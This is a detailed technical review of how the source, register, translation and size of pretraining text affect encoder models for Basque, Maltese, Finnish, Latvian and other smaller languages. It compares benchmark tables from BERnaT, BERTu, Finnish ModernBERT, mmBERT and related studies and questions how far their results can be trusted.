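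XLM-R was originally pretrained on CC100, so the extra training on that corpus gave the model no new text. Van Noord and colleagues had thought this might be a slight disadvantage. After seeing the results, they suspected it had helped, but they could not say how. CC100's first place is therefore poor evidence about text quality, and comparing the other three corpora is more informative.

Ranks also make small differences look large. On Slovenian names, XLM-R scored 88.8% before the extra training and between 89.8% and 90.7% after it, depending on the corpus. On another task, choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event, most models scored only 54 to 61%. None of the tasks was topic or sentiment classification.

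The conclusion that quality hardly matters applies to corpora that are mostly usable and to a model that had already been trained on the language. It may not extend to Maltese, the worst case in the ratings, where 164 of the 200 paragraphs from mC4 were in the wrong language or not language at all. The team did not pretrain a Maltese model.

### Basque tweets against Basque news

The comparison of FinBERT and mBERT did not show how much of the gap on forum posts came from the forum text in FinBERT's corpus. No one has published a Finnish experiment that would answer this, but a Basque one comes close. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) pretrained encoders on standard text, on text they called diverse, or on both. The standard corpus has 1.22 billion words of news, Wikipedia, books and filtered web pages. The diverse corpus has 188 million words of social media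 posts and 21 million from Basque classics, many of them in dialects that predate the standard language.

The team trained each version in three sizes and fine-tuned every model three times per task. Individual scores vary a lot, partly because the test sets are small, so the table shows averages across the three sizes.

| Task | Texts | Standard | Diverse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | news | 75.9 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
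| Sentiment | tweets | 68.0 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Stance | tweets | 63.5 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Purpose of a request | Facebook | 76.9 | 77.5 | 76.7 |

The diverse corpus had about a sixth as many words as the standard one. It produced better classifiers for tweets and slightly worse ones for news. This is stronger evidence than the Finnish comparison that domain matters, because all the models are monolingual and have the same design. However, the team built a new vocabulary from each corpus. The standard tokenizer split social media and historical text into 1.62 pieces per word and the diverse one into 1.42, so part of the benefit may have come from the tokenizer.

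The effect of two or three points is also much smaller than FinBERT's lead of 5 to 25 points over mBERT on forum posts. Equal gaps were unlikely, because the tasks are different and the standard Basque corpus included web pages as well as formal prose. Still, the small effect suggests that the forum text was only one of several reasons for FinBERT's lead.

Azurmendi and colleagues found that matching the pretraining text to the task mattered most when there were fewer than 10,000 labelled examples. With more labels, the standard models usually did best whatever the style of the test. FinBERT's lead on forum posts also shrank as the number of labelled posts grew. The extreme case was inference between sentences in Basque dialects, for which the models had 392,000 training pairs translated from English. The largest standard model scored 74.1% and the largest diverse one 63.7%, even though the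 test was in dialect.

Training on both corpora was the safest choice for the largest models because it gave the best average on both standard and non-standard tasks. The smallest models usually did better when trained on only one kind of text.

### News, opinions and instructions

Many small corpora consist mainly of news, because newspapers publish a lot of clean text. An experiment with English text suggests that news may be poor training data for a general-purpose model. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by register, the linguists' term for a kind of text tied to a situation, such as a news report, recipe or interview. They then trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens from each register. The models predict the next word, and they were tested on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning.

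The model trained on news was among the worst. Models trained on instructions, descriptions or opinion all did better. Opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well. A random mixture of all the web text beat each of the nine main registers. Combining instructions, descriptions and opinion gave the best results, and also beat FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Adding forum discussions and transcribed speech lowered the scores.

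The last finding seems to conflict with the Finnish and Basque evidence that informal text is useful, probably because the tests differed. Myntti and colleagues used questions about science, everyday reasoning and general knowledge, none of which required a model to handle slang or misspellings. The ranking of their models also changed from test to test. The instructions model was among the best at questions about physical objects but among the worst at general knowledge, where the news model did relatively well. A corpus full of news may still be a good choice for classifying news topics, as the Basque results suggest.

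The model pretrained on machine-translated web pages was one of the three weakest. The researchers did not choose or translate these pages themselves, so the poor result may be due to the kind of pages as much as to the translation. Other teams that translated text specifically for pretraining got better results.

### Basque text translated from Spanish

In *Not Enough Data to Pre-train Your Language Model?*, Urbizu and colleagues translated a Spanish corpus of 3 billion words into 2.17 billion words of Basque. They pretrained BERT models on the translation and on two corpora of native Basque text, then tested the models on nine tasks.

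| Pretraining text | Words | Average of nine tasks | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native, mixed sources | 351 million | 73.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| Native, news and Wikipedia | 125 million | 72.0 | 76.9 | 70.2 |
| Translated, mixed Spanish sources | 2.17 billion | 71.4 | 73.3 | 68.8 |
| Translated, local news | 378 million | 72.2 | 75.9 | 69.8 |

On average, the model trained only on translated text scored close to the one trained on 125 million native words, although it had 17 times as much text. On topic classification, the translated-text model scored 3.6 points lower, several times the variation between runs.

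The researchers suspected that the Spanish text covered the wrong subjects. It hardly mentioned anything specific to the Basque Country, and its vocabulary lacked many local names. They collected Spanish-language news from the Basque Country and translated that instead. This corpus was about a sixth the size of the first translated one but raised the topic score by 2.6 points. The amount of text mattered less than whether it covered the same places, people and events as the articles to be classified.

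To measure the effect of translation with subject matter and size held constant, Urbizu and colleagues used texts that existed in both Basque and Spanish. They pretrained one model on 29 million words of the original Basque and another on a Basque translation of the Spanish versions. The translation contained 16% fewer different words. It did only modest harm, as the model trained on it scored 68.7% on average, compared with 69.2% for the model trained on the original. The loss was larger on topic classification, at 1.5 points. In a sample of 100 sentences from the large translated corpus, bilingual readers had judged 71% to be correct translations and 91% to be correct Basque, so a mistranslated sentence can still teach a model Basque grammar.

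A developer would normally add translations to native text instead of replacing it. Combining the 351 million native words with the large translated corpus lowered the average from 73.4% to 72.4%, apparently because four-fifths of the mixture was translated. Repeating the native text until it made up 80% of the mixture brought the average to 73.5%. This gain of 0.07 points over native text alone is far too small to distinguish from chance, though the researchers counted it as a small improvement.

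Building a translation system also requires paired sentences in the two languages. The team trained its system on 8.6 million pairs of Spanish and Basque sentences. Halving that number hardly affected the system's quality, but many languages do not have even 4 million pairs.

### Translation for 36 languages

European projects have since done the same on a far larger scale, for models that generate text. OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM, two efforts to build open models for Europe's languages, worked together on a translated corpus. According to OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025), the work received 3 million GPU hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Wang, Lu and colleagues had already translated an English web corpus into nine languages, producing 1.7 trillion tokens. Their paper, *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, reports that this corpus improved multilingual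 models.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (*MultiSynt/MT*, 2026) made the European collaboration's corpus by translating 155 million English web pages that scored highly on a quality filter. It has about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, including Finnish. For Irish, it contains 153 times as much text as the largest comparable native collection.

The team pretrained models with about 2 billion parameters on translated or native text and compared them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. After 28 billion tokens, the translated-text models matched the average score that the native-text models reached after 100 billion. With 100 billion tokens each, the translated-text models scored about 15% higher.

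Idahl and colleagues acknowledged that the gain may have come entirely from the quality of the English pages rather than from translation. The native web text had not been filtered as strictly. But filtering that strictly might leave very little native text in a small language, so the comparison is still relevant in practice. They did each training run only once, and none of the five languages is among those with the least text.

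Many of the tests were translations from English, which probably favoured models trained on translated English. Tests written in Norwegian gave the opposite result. Models trained on native Norwegian text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they stayed ahead throughout training.

Finnish was not among the five languages in the main comparison, but it was in two fluency tests. In one, another language model compared sentence continuations in Finnish and four other languages, and on average rated the translated-text models at least as highly as the native-text ones. In the other, people chose between pairs of continuations without knowing which model had written them. Finnish readers chose the native-text model more often, as did readers of Swedish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. There were only 482 judgements across six languages, about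 half of them for Swedish, so the researchers called the pattern preliminary.

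## Maltese: a small corpus made mostly of official documents

Maltese has little text of most kinds, but it has a lot of official text because it is an official language of the European Union. Micallef, Gatt and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language*, pretrained models on a corpus that is about three-quarters official documents and tested them on informal online comments. Their Maltese model reached a macro-F1 of 79.0% in judging whether a comment was positive or negative, compared with 56.0% for mBERT, which was pretrained on 104 other languages. The team also ran separate experiments on the source and the amount of text.

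### Where 467 million tokens came from

Maltese is a Semitic language written in the Latin alphabet, with many words borrowed from Italian and English. The need for translation into Maltese has grown greatly since it became an official EU language in 2004, but text is still scarce in many fields (Portelli, 2026, *AI-based translation quality for low-resource languages*).

Linguists had rejected most of the Maltese paragraphs in the web corpus mC4, and Micallef and colleagues found text that looked like poor machine translation in the Maltese part of OSCAR, another web corpus. They therefore collected text from specific sources instead of relying on a web crawl, removed duplicates and sentences in other languages, and sorted the rest into 19 domains.

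| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EU documents | 135.8 million | 29% |
| EU law | 98.6 million | 21% |
| Parliamentary records | 82.3 million | 18% |
| Government gazette | 39.8 million | 9% |
| Non-fiction from the university library | 21.2 million | 5% |
| Maltese news sites | 17.7 million | 4% |
| General web pages | 14.7 million | 3% |
| Blogs | 14.6 million | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 1.9 million | 0.4% |
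| Ten other domains | 40.0 million | 9% |

The first four sources make up 76% of the corpus. Court records, Maltese law and other official material among the ten smaller domains bring the official share above 80%. The Maltese Wikipedia is less than half the size of the Quechua corpus, the smallest in the earlier table of corpus sizes.

### Two models and two Wikipedia-only versions

The monolingual model, BERTu, is a standard-sized BERT with a vocabulary of 52,000 entries. The team pretrained it from scratch on 85% of the corpus, making about 30 passes, and kept the rest for validation. The other model, mBERTu, is mBERT pretrained further on the same text. mBERT's vocabulary has 99 unused entries, which the team replaced with Maltese tokens. They also trained a version of each model on the Maltese Wikipedia alone.

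The sentiment data are comments on news articles and social media posts. Martínez-García, Badia and Barnes (2021) combined them from two earlier collections for *Evaluating morphological typology in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*. Micallef and colleagues report a total of 815 sentences but probably meant 851, since the original dataset has 595 for training, 85 for development and 171 for testing.

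The table gives average scores over five runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation for sentiment.

| Model | Sentiment | Word classes | Parsing | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTu, Wikipedia only | 54.0 ± 2.7 | 97.3 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| mBERT | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 97.3 | 77.2 | 65.4 |
| mBERTu, Wikipedia only | 56.1 ± 3.2 | 98.0 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| mBERTu, full corpus | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 98.7 | 87.9 | 86.6 |
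| BERTu, full corpus | 79.0 ± 2.0 | 98.6 | 88.1 | 86.8 |

The three lowest sentiment scores are not far above guessing. In *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025), a later benchmark, several models scored exactly 26.0% or 39.4% on the same task. If the classes split about 35 to 65, a program that gave every comment the same label would get one of those two scores, depending on the label. With that split, choosing labels by coin toss would average about 49%.

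BERTu scores 23 points higher than mBERT on sentiment but only 1.3 points higher on word classes, where runs varied by less than 0.2 points. mBERT already got more than 97% of word classes right, which left little room for improvement. BERTu closes about half the gap between mBERT's score and a perfect score on each of sentiment, word classes and parsing.

The tasks differed more clearly in how much they gained from a little Maltese text. Continued pretraining on the Maltese Wikipedia removed about a quarter of mBERT's errors in tagging word classes and parsing sentences but did not change its sentiment score. Micallef and colleagues suggested that a multilingual model can reuse the grammatical structure that related languages share, while sentiment depends more on each language's own words.

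### Wikipedia against a mixture of the same size

The kind of text could also explain why Wikipedia did not help with sentiment. To test this, the team pretrained BERTu and mBERTu on 79,134 sentences from mixed domains, the same number as in the Maltese Wikipedia. The token counts are also similar, because sentences average 24 tokens in Wikipedia and 22 in the whole corpus.

On sentiment, the mixed-domain BERTu beat mBERT and the Wikipedia-only versions of BERTu and mBERTu. Mixed text was also better than Wikipedia alone for part-of-speech tagging. In parsing, it helped mBERTu slightly and hurt BERTu slightly. Wikipedia was usually the weaker source, as in the French experiment.

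Pretraining on Wikipedia worked better than pretraining on mixed text for recognizing names, a task on which mBERTu with mixed text scored lower than the original mBERT. The sentences in that task come from Wikipedia, so the researchers took the result as evidence for matching the pretraining text to the task.

The team attributed the sentiment result to Wikipedia's neutral, structured style. But the mixture contained little informal text. If the team sampled each source in proportion to its size, about 58,000 of the sentences came from the four main official sources and fewer than 6,000 from blogs and general web pages. Variety may have helped as much as informality. Alternatively, parliamentary debate may be closer to online comments than an encyclopedia is, because it contains arguments and opinions.

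Both small models could probably have done better with longer training. Thirty passes over the Maltese Wikipedia come to roughly 50 million words, far less training than Urbizu and colleagues recommended for a corpus of 5 million words. The comparison between Wikipedia and the mixture is still fair because both models were trained on the same short schedule. But the gap between the Wikipedia models and the full-corpus ones partly reflects the amount of training.

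### How the gains slow

To measure the effect of corpus size, Micallef and colleagues pretrained models on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the corpus. With 10%, or about 47 million tokens, both BERTu and mBERTu already beat mBERT on sentiment analysis, identifying word classes and parsing. Most of BERTu's disadvantage against mBERTu had also disappeared. Recognising names took more text, and BERTu caught up with mBERTu only at around 70% of the corpus.

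The researchers described the gains as linear with exponential increases in data. In other words, if *D* is the number of tokens, the score follows roughly

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *D*,

where *a* and *b* are constants for the task. Each tenfold increase in text then adds the same number of points, *b*. On that pattern, going from the small mixture (0.38% of the corpus) to 10% would bring nearly three-fifths of the total gain, and the remaining 90% of the corpus would bring the rest.

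More text did not always improve the results. BERTu did better on sentiment with 70% of the corpus than with all of it, and mBERTu did better on names with 50%. The researchers suspected that the relationship between training steps and batch size was the cause. They had scaled both down with the corpus to keep the number of passes over the text constant, so a model with ten times the text also processed ten times as many tokens in training. The Finnish and French experiments kept the amount of training constant instead, and found less benefit from extra text on most tasks. Some of the apparent effect of corpus size in Maltese may therefore be due to longer training.

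### Did the official text help with comments?

BERTu learned to classify informal comments even though most of its corpus is official prose. The corpus also contains 29 million tokens of blogs and general web pages, so official prose alone might not have been enough. In the 36-model experiment, a model pretrained on 25 million words of Swahili web text scored six points higher than mBERT on sentiment classification, so the informal part of the Maltese corpus might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

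The official text may also resemble the comments. One of the two collections in the sentiment set contains online opinions about the Maltese government's 2018 budget. Parliamentary records would cover many of the same subjects, such as taxes and pensions, in the words of people arguing about them.

A better vocabulary is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. mBERTu kept nearly all of mBERT's vocabulary, with only 99 new entries, and still gained 21 points on sentiment. Its remaining gap to BERTu was not statistically significant.

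Pretraining one model without the blogs and web pages, and another on those alone, would show what each part of the corpus contributed. Until someone does this, practical advice is limited. A developer in a similar position has good reason to use official text and to look for even a modest amount of informal writing to add to it.

### What 171 test comments can settle

Chaudhary, Micallef and Borg (2024), in *Topic Classification and Headline Generation for Maltese using a Public News Corpus*, warned that such a small dataset encourages overfitting and makes scores vary with the random seed. The standard deviations in the table reflect only that variation between runs. The choice of test comments adds a margin of error of about six points to a score near 80%. The 2.2-point difference between BERTu and mBERTu amounts to about four comments, but the 23-point gap between BERTu and mBERT is far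 too large to be due to the choice of test comments.

Its exact size is less certain, because it depends on how the researchers fine-tuned the models. Two later studies used the same sentiment data with new fine-tuning setups:

| Study | mBERT | BERTu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micallef and colleagues, 2022 | 56.0 | 79.0 | 23.0 |
| Micallef and Borg, 2025 | 64.7 | 83.0 | 18.3 |
| Micallef, Habash and Borg, 2025 | 65.4 | 82.5 | 17.1 |

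mBERT gained about nine points without seeing any more Maltese in pretraining. One difference is that Micallef and Borg halved the batch size to 16, which gives the model twice as many updates per pass. The 2022 setup may have given mBERT too few, the same problem that researchers had found with English BERT on small datasets.

The third row comes from Micallef, Habash and Borg (2025), *Data Augmentation for Maltese NLP using Transliterated and Machine Translated Arabic Data*, which tested whether labelled text in a related language could help. The researchers rewrote 15,305 labelled Arabic sentences in Maltese spelling, letter by letter, and fine-tuned BERTu on them before the Maltese comments. Its sentiment score rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, a difference of about five comments. A more elaborate conversion that took account of Arabic grammar brought no gain on sentiment, so the improvement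 could easily be chance. The evidence is better for recognising names, where machine-translated Arabic raised BERTu's score from 58.3% to 67.3% on 2,109 test sentences.

One result in the 2025 benchmark casts doubt on the sentiment test. mT5, a multilingual model from Google that generates text, scored 100% after fine-tuning. Micallef and Borg could not explain the score, but suggested that the task was simple and that a multilingual model might handle comments mixing Maltese with English well. These reasons don't seem enough to explain perfect agreement with human labels, especially as mT5 did no better than mBERT on three of the benchmark's four other classification tasks. An error in the data or the scoring is more likely.

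### Larger tests from 2024 to 2026

The benchmark also has four topic classification tasks. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

| Texts | Training examples | mBERT | BERTu | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments (sentiment) | 595 | 64.7 | 83.0 | 52% |
| General sentences | 701 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 39% |
| Bible verses | 860 | 47.7 | 77.5 | 57% |
| News articles | 10,784 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 11% |
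| EU laws | 17,521 | 60.7 | 67.1 | 16% |

BERTu has its largest advantage on Bible verses and comments. If domain were the main factor, the advantage should be largest on EU laws, since half of BERTu's pretraining text is EU law and other EU documents. The number of labelled examples fits the pattern better, since BERTu's advantage is large with fewer than 1,000 examples and small with more than 10,000. FinBERT's lead over mBERT also shrank as labels were added. But the Maltese tasks differ in other ways too. An article or a law can have several topics, and many laws are too long for the models to process in full.

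Pretraining on Maltese seems to matter less for classifying news by topic. Chaudhary and colleagues, who built the news task, found that an English BERT scored 61.5%, about the same as mBERT, while BERTu scored 67.0%. Names and borrowed words probably identify many of the topics. BERTu's pretraining data also included the sentences of these articles, unlabeled and in shuffled order, so its lead may be slightly inflated.

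The corpus has hardly grown since 2022. In *Language Data and Language Technologies Research in Malta*, Borg (2025) still put it at about 467 million tokens, and listed collecting more data and adapting large language models to Maltese among the group's current projects. In 2026, the university's Maltese Language Resources Server (MLRS) released a sentiment classifier, *BERTu (Maltese Sentiment Analysis)*, with a new dataset, but the classifier still uses the 2022 encoder.

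*SentiMalti* (Caruana, Vella and colleagues, 2026) describes a new dataset of 2,327 sentences from YouTube, Reddit and Facebook, which the researchers combined with earlier data for a total of 3,772. Fine-tuned BERTu scored 68.4% on the combined test set. This is not comparable with the earlier 79.0%, because the new data include neutral comments as a third class. The researchers did not compare BERTu with mBERT or a Wikipedia-only model, only with other multilingual models, so the larger dataset does not yet give a better estimate of how much the Maltese corpus helped.

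## Finnish ModernBERT: a few relevant languages instead of a hundred

Most of the models described so far cover either one language or about a hundred. The bilingual BERT of 2020 suggested an intermediate option, because it added English to Finnish with little loss in performance. In 2025, researchers from three Finnish universities went further and pretrained six encoders on the languages they considered relevant to Finland. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* compares these encoders with FinBERT and multilingual models. The new encoders can process much longer texts, but the 2019 FinBERT did as well or better on most tests with short Finnish texts.

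### Half the text is Finnish

This is the mix of text for the first and longest stage of training:

| Language | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 209 billion | 53.6% |
| English | 81 billion | 20.7% |
| Swedish | 80 billion | 20.5% |
| Program code | 14 billion | 3.6% |
| Translated sentence pairs | 4 billion | 1.0% |
| Northern Sámi | 1.1 billion | 0.3% |
| Latin | 0.9 billion | 0.3% |

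Latin is there because medical texts use Latin terms. The Finnish figure includes repeats, as the team had about 51 billion tokens of Finnish and trained on them four times on average. Even without the repeats, that is roughly ten times as much Finnish as FinBERT's developers had. Three web collections supply 85% of the Finnish tokens, the Suomi24 forum 9%, Yle news 3% and Wikipedia 2%. Forum posts therefore make up a smaller share than in FinBERT's training, where they were about a third of the examples.

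For Northern Sámi, the team found only 35 million tokens and repeated them 30 times. The only test they knew of, 68 English sentences with Sámi translations, does not suit an encoder, so they could not measure what the models had learned of the language.

The corpus also includes the Yle archive and a collection of Ylilauta posts, the two sources of the 2019 topic tests. The new models were therefore probably trained on many of the test texts, though without their labels. The researchers did not run those tests, but anyone who does will have to take this overlap into account.

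### Vocabulary and longer context

The encoders follow the design of ModernBERT and come in three sizes, with 6, 22 or 28 layers. Each size has two versions with different vocabulary sizes. For one version, the team used a formula that predicts the best vocabulary size for a given amount of computation, which gave 27,264, 42,240 and 55,616 entries. The other version has 128,000 entries.

The vocabularies sized by the formula are small for so many languages. The middle one has fewer entries than FinBERT's vocabulary, which covers only Finnish. The new tokenizers' fertility (the average number of tokens per word) was similar to that of other multilingual tokenizers, so these models probably lack FinBERT's advantage of splitting Finnish words into larger pieces.

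FinBERT reads at most 512 tokens, or about 360 words of ordinary Finnish. The new models read up to 8,192 tokens with the large vocabulary and about 16,000 with the small vocabularies. The team trained them on passages of 1,024 tokens for the first 85% of the steps, then lengthened the passages in six stages over the next 12%. In the last 3%, they adjusted the parameters by smaller and smaller amounts and used text they considered especially good.

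A model also needs to know where each token stands in the text. ModernBERT marks positions by rotating pairs of numbers, and pair *i* turns by the following angle from one token to the next:

θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the list of numbers and *b* is a constant. A larger *b* slows the rotation, which should help with long texts but makes neighbouring positions look more alike. In the layers that read the whole text, the team raised *b* from 160,000 to 1,000,000. This shrinks the angle between neighbouring tokens from 0.0025 to 0.001 radians for a pair in the middle of the list.

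### FinBERT on short texts

The team used EuroEval, a set of benchmarks with only 1,024 training examples per task. They searched for the best learning rate for each model and averaged ten runs. The comparison included mmBERT, a model for 1,833 languages built on the same ModernBERT design (Marone, Weller and colleagues, *mmBERT*, 2025). It did not include EuroBERT, another multilingual encoder from 2025, so there is no EuroBERT score to compare with FinBERT's.

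The table gives the Finnish results in per cent, as macro-F1 for sentiment and grammaticality (deciding whether a sentence is grammatical) and F1 for the other two tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Names | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 125 million | 95.1 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 56.2 |
| FinBERT-large | 355 million | 95.9 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| XLM-R-large | 561 million | 95.2 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 56.7 |
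| mmBERT-base | 308 million | 90.3 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 38.4 |
| Finnish ModernBERT, tiny | 52 million | 88.1 | 51.9 | 52.5 | 29.6 |
| – with large vocabulary | 129 million | 89.7 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Finnish ModernBERT, base | 143 million | 92.3 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 30.0 |
| – with large vocabulary | 209 million | 90.0 | 71.3 | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Finnish ModernBERT, large | 401 million | 94.0 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 43.5 |
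| – with large vocabulary | 475 million | 94.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 44.7 |

FinBERT beat all six new models on sentiment, only the smallest of which has fewer parameters. Its lead over the largest is within the margin of error, which is about a point because EuroEval's test sets have at most 2,048 items. Its lead of three to five points over mmBERT and the two middle-sized models exceeds that margin. FinBERT lost to the large new models only on grammaticality, where FinBERT-large scored highest.

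Even the largest new model scored about ten points lower than FinBERT on recognising names and answering questions. The researchers suspected that the larger *b* was the cause, since both tasks depend on telling neighbouring words apart.

In Swedish and English, the best monolingual model led on both classification tasks. These scores are also macro-F1.

| Model | Swedish sentiment | Swedish grammaticality | English sentiment | English grammaticality |
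|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best monolingual model | 76.1 | 87.7 | 62.7 | 87.0 |
| XLM-R-large | 70.2 | 85.8 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| mmBERT-base | 65.3 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 73.2 |
| Finnish ModernBERT, large | 71.4 | 84.5 | 49.4 | 74.9 |
| – with large vocabulary | 69.4 | 87.3 | 55.0 | 77.4 |

A single large Finnish ModernBERT classifies short Finnish and Swedish texts about as well as XLM-R-large. XLM-R's low score on English grammaticality has an uncertainty of almost ten points, so some of its runs probably failed.

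### Five languages or 1,833 in the same network

Finnish ModernBERT-base and mmBERT-base have the same number of layers and about 110 million parameters each, not counting vocabulary embeddings, so comparing them is close to a direct test of whether leaving most of the world's languages out of pretraining helps.

In Finnish, the benefit was small. The two base models scored 90.0% and 92.3% on sentiment, compared with 90.3% for mmBERT. They beat mmBERT by 2 to 11 points on grammaticality but did worse on names and question answering. mmBERT was trained on 3 trillion tokens across all languages, compared with about 400 billion for the Finnish models, and this may have made up for its lack of focus on a few languages. The Finnish models' larger *b* may also have lowered their scores, since mmBERT kept *b* at 160,000.

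FinBERT-large and XLM-R-large are a similar pair, each with about 300 million parameters outside the vocabulary. FinBERT-large scored 0.7 points higher on sentiment and 4.6 higher on grammaticality, but XLM-R was better at names. The curse of multilinguality evidently lowers Finnish sentiment scores only slightly in a network of this size. According to Marone and colleagues, XLM-R also processed 6 trillion tokens in training, more than any other encoder up to 2025.

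### The last 3% of training

The researchers tried two selections of text for the final stage. One was 94% English, mainly educational web pages and Wikipedia. For the other, they used a classifier to score Finnish and Swedish web pages for educational value and kept the better ones, which made the mix 55% Finnish. They also tested the models as they stood before the final stage. These are the macro-F1 scores for the versions with the large vocabulary:

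| Task | Model size | No final stage | Mostly English | Mostly Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish sentiment | base | 90.9 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Finnish sentiment | large | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Finnish grammaticality | base | 63.5 | 71.3 | 65.8 |
| Finnish grammaticality | large | 76.1 | 76.4 | 77.8 |
| Swedish sentiment | large | 70.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| Swedish grammaticality | large | 86.3 | 87.3 | 82.2 |

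Choosing the English or the Finnish selection made no clear difference to sentiment classification. On Finnish grammaticality, the English selection worked better for the base model and the Finnish one for the large model, so the researchers called the value of the educational text unconfirmed. This stage used only about 5 billion of about 360 billion training tokens, which may be too few to matter. The comparison is fair only for these versions, because for the small-vocabulary models the English selection had about twice as many tokens as the Finnish one.

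### Where long documents change the order

XLM-R-large beat the Finnish ModernBERTs on most of the short tasks but lost to them on long documents. The long-document test was to find the right document for a query, and the median document was about 2,300 tokens long. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right document is nearer the top of the first ten results. The best Finnish ModernBERT scored 0.311, XLM-R-large 0.166 and mmBERT-base 0.072.

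XLM-R reads only the first 512 tokens, so it missed most of a typical document. That limit cannot explain mmBERT's poor result, because mmBERT reads 8,192 tokens. mmBERT had also done better than XLM-R at retrieving shorter documents. The cause may be its fine-tuning, because the Finnish team settled on a learning rate one tenth of the one Marone and colleagues found best for retrieval.

According to the paper's abstract, the new models outperform monolingual ones on tasks that need more than 512 tokens. In the published scores, however, the only monolingual models they outperform are two older English ones. The English ModernBERT-large scored 0.343, higher than any of the new Finnish models, and FinBERT was not tested.

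The team also didn't test classification of long documents. FinBERT would have to cut a long court ruling or medical record after about 360 words, so a model that reads the whole text could well do better. The gain is likely to be small for news topics, because an article's subject is usually clear from the first few paragraphs.

### How mmBERT and EuroBERT treat small languages

mmBERT's developers added languages in three stages and hid fewer tokens each time.

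| Stage | Languages | Training tokens | Tokens hidden | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2.3 trillion | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 110 | 600 billion | 15% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1,833 | 100 billion | 5% | 0.3 |

The exponent τ controls how evenly training samples web text from different languages. If a language has *n* tokens, its share of the training is proportional to *n*^τ. A language with a thousandth as much text as another gets 1/126 as many training tokens when τ is 0.7, but 1/8 as many when it is 0.3. Small languages are added late in training and then get a relatively large share. Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating a small corpus more than about five times, and they expected a model already trained on Icelandic, for example, to learn Faroese quickly.

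To test this, the team ran the third stage with and without the extra languages. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions in English and tested them in two of the languages added last. The extra languages raised F1 by 12.1 points in Tigrinya and 15.4 in Faroese. The final model merges the parameters of several versions and keeps most of this gain.

The experiment shows that a little text in a language is much better than none. No version of mmBERT was trained on Faroese from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether adding the text late is better than adding it early. It also does not show how late addition affects topic or sentiment classification.

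Other researchers' tests also favour covering small languages. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had models choose the grammatical sentence from pairs in Faroese. XLM-R, which has no Faroese in its training text, chose correctly 72.8% of the time, mmBERT 87.9%, and a model pretrained on Faroese alone 98.3%. mmBERT came much closer to the monolingual model in parsing Maltese, where XLM-R scored 78.5%, mmBERT 86.6% and a model pretrained on Maltese alone 88.5%.

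*EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for 15 European and widely spoken global languages, leaving out smaller ones such as Finnish. Covering fewer languages did not make the model more accurate than mmBERT. On inference between sentences in ten of EuroBERT's languages, its smallest version averaged 71.9% and mmBERT-base 77.7%. mmBERT-small scored 75.8%, although it has 140 million parameters and the smallest EuroBERT has 210 million. The two teams used different text and training methods, which seem to have mattered more than the number of languages.

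### Three designs on the same Latvian text

FinBERT's lead over Finnish ModernBERT could come from its focus on one language or from its older design. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (Znotins, 2026) helps to separate these explanations because it compares models of three designs, all pretrained on the same Latvian corpus with the same tokenizer and 100 billion training tokens. The corpus has 6.4 billion words from web pages, news, books, comments and tweets.

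The three designs are ModernBERT, DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. DeBERTaV3 has a different training task. A small helper network fills the gaps in a sentence with plausible words, and the main model decides for every token whether it is original or replaced. The main model therefore learns from all the tokens, not only the hidden ones.

| Model | Parameters | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Names | Question answering |
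|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian DeBERTaV3 | 111 million | 69.3 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 69.2 |
| Latvian RoBERTa | 124 million | 66.7 | 78.6 | 88.7 | 58.1 |
| Latvian ModernBERT, base | 136 million | 63.6 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 69.0 |
| Latvian ModernBERT, large | 377 million | 66.1 | 79.2 | 85.9 | 73.6 |
| XLM-R-large | 560 million | 68.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 71.6 |
| XLM-R-base | 278 million | 64.4 | 70.1 | 83.6 | 51.6 |
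| mmBERT-base | 307 million | 62.8 | 71.7 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| mBERT | 178 million | 53.0 | 61.8 | 81.0 | 47.0 |

ModernBERT-base did worse than RoBERTa on sentiment and names, so the design may explain part of Finnish ModernBERT's weakness on those tasks. The sentiment gap is uncertain because ModernBERT's score varied by about four points between runs. On question answering, however, the Latvian ModernBERT beat RoBERTa by 11 points, while the Finnish one lost badly to FinBERT, so the design alone cannot explain that loss. The larger *b* or the mix of languages is a more likely cause.

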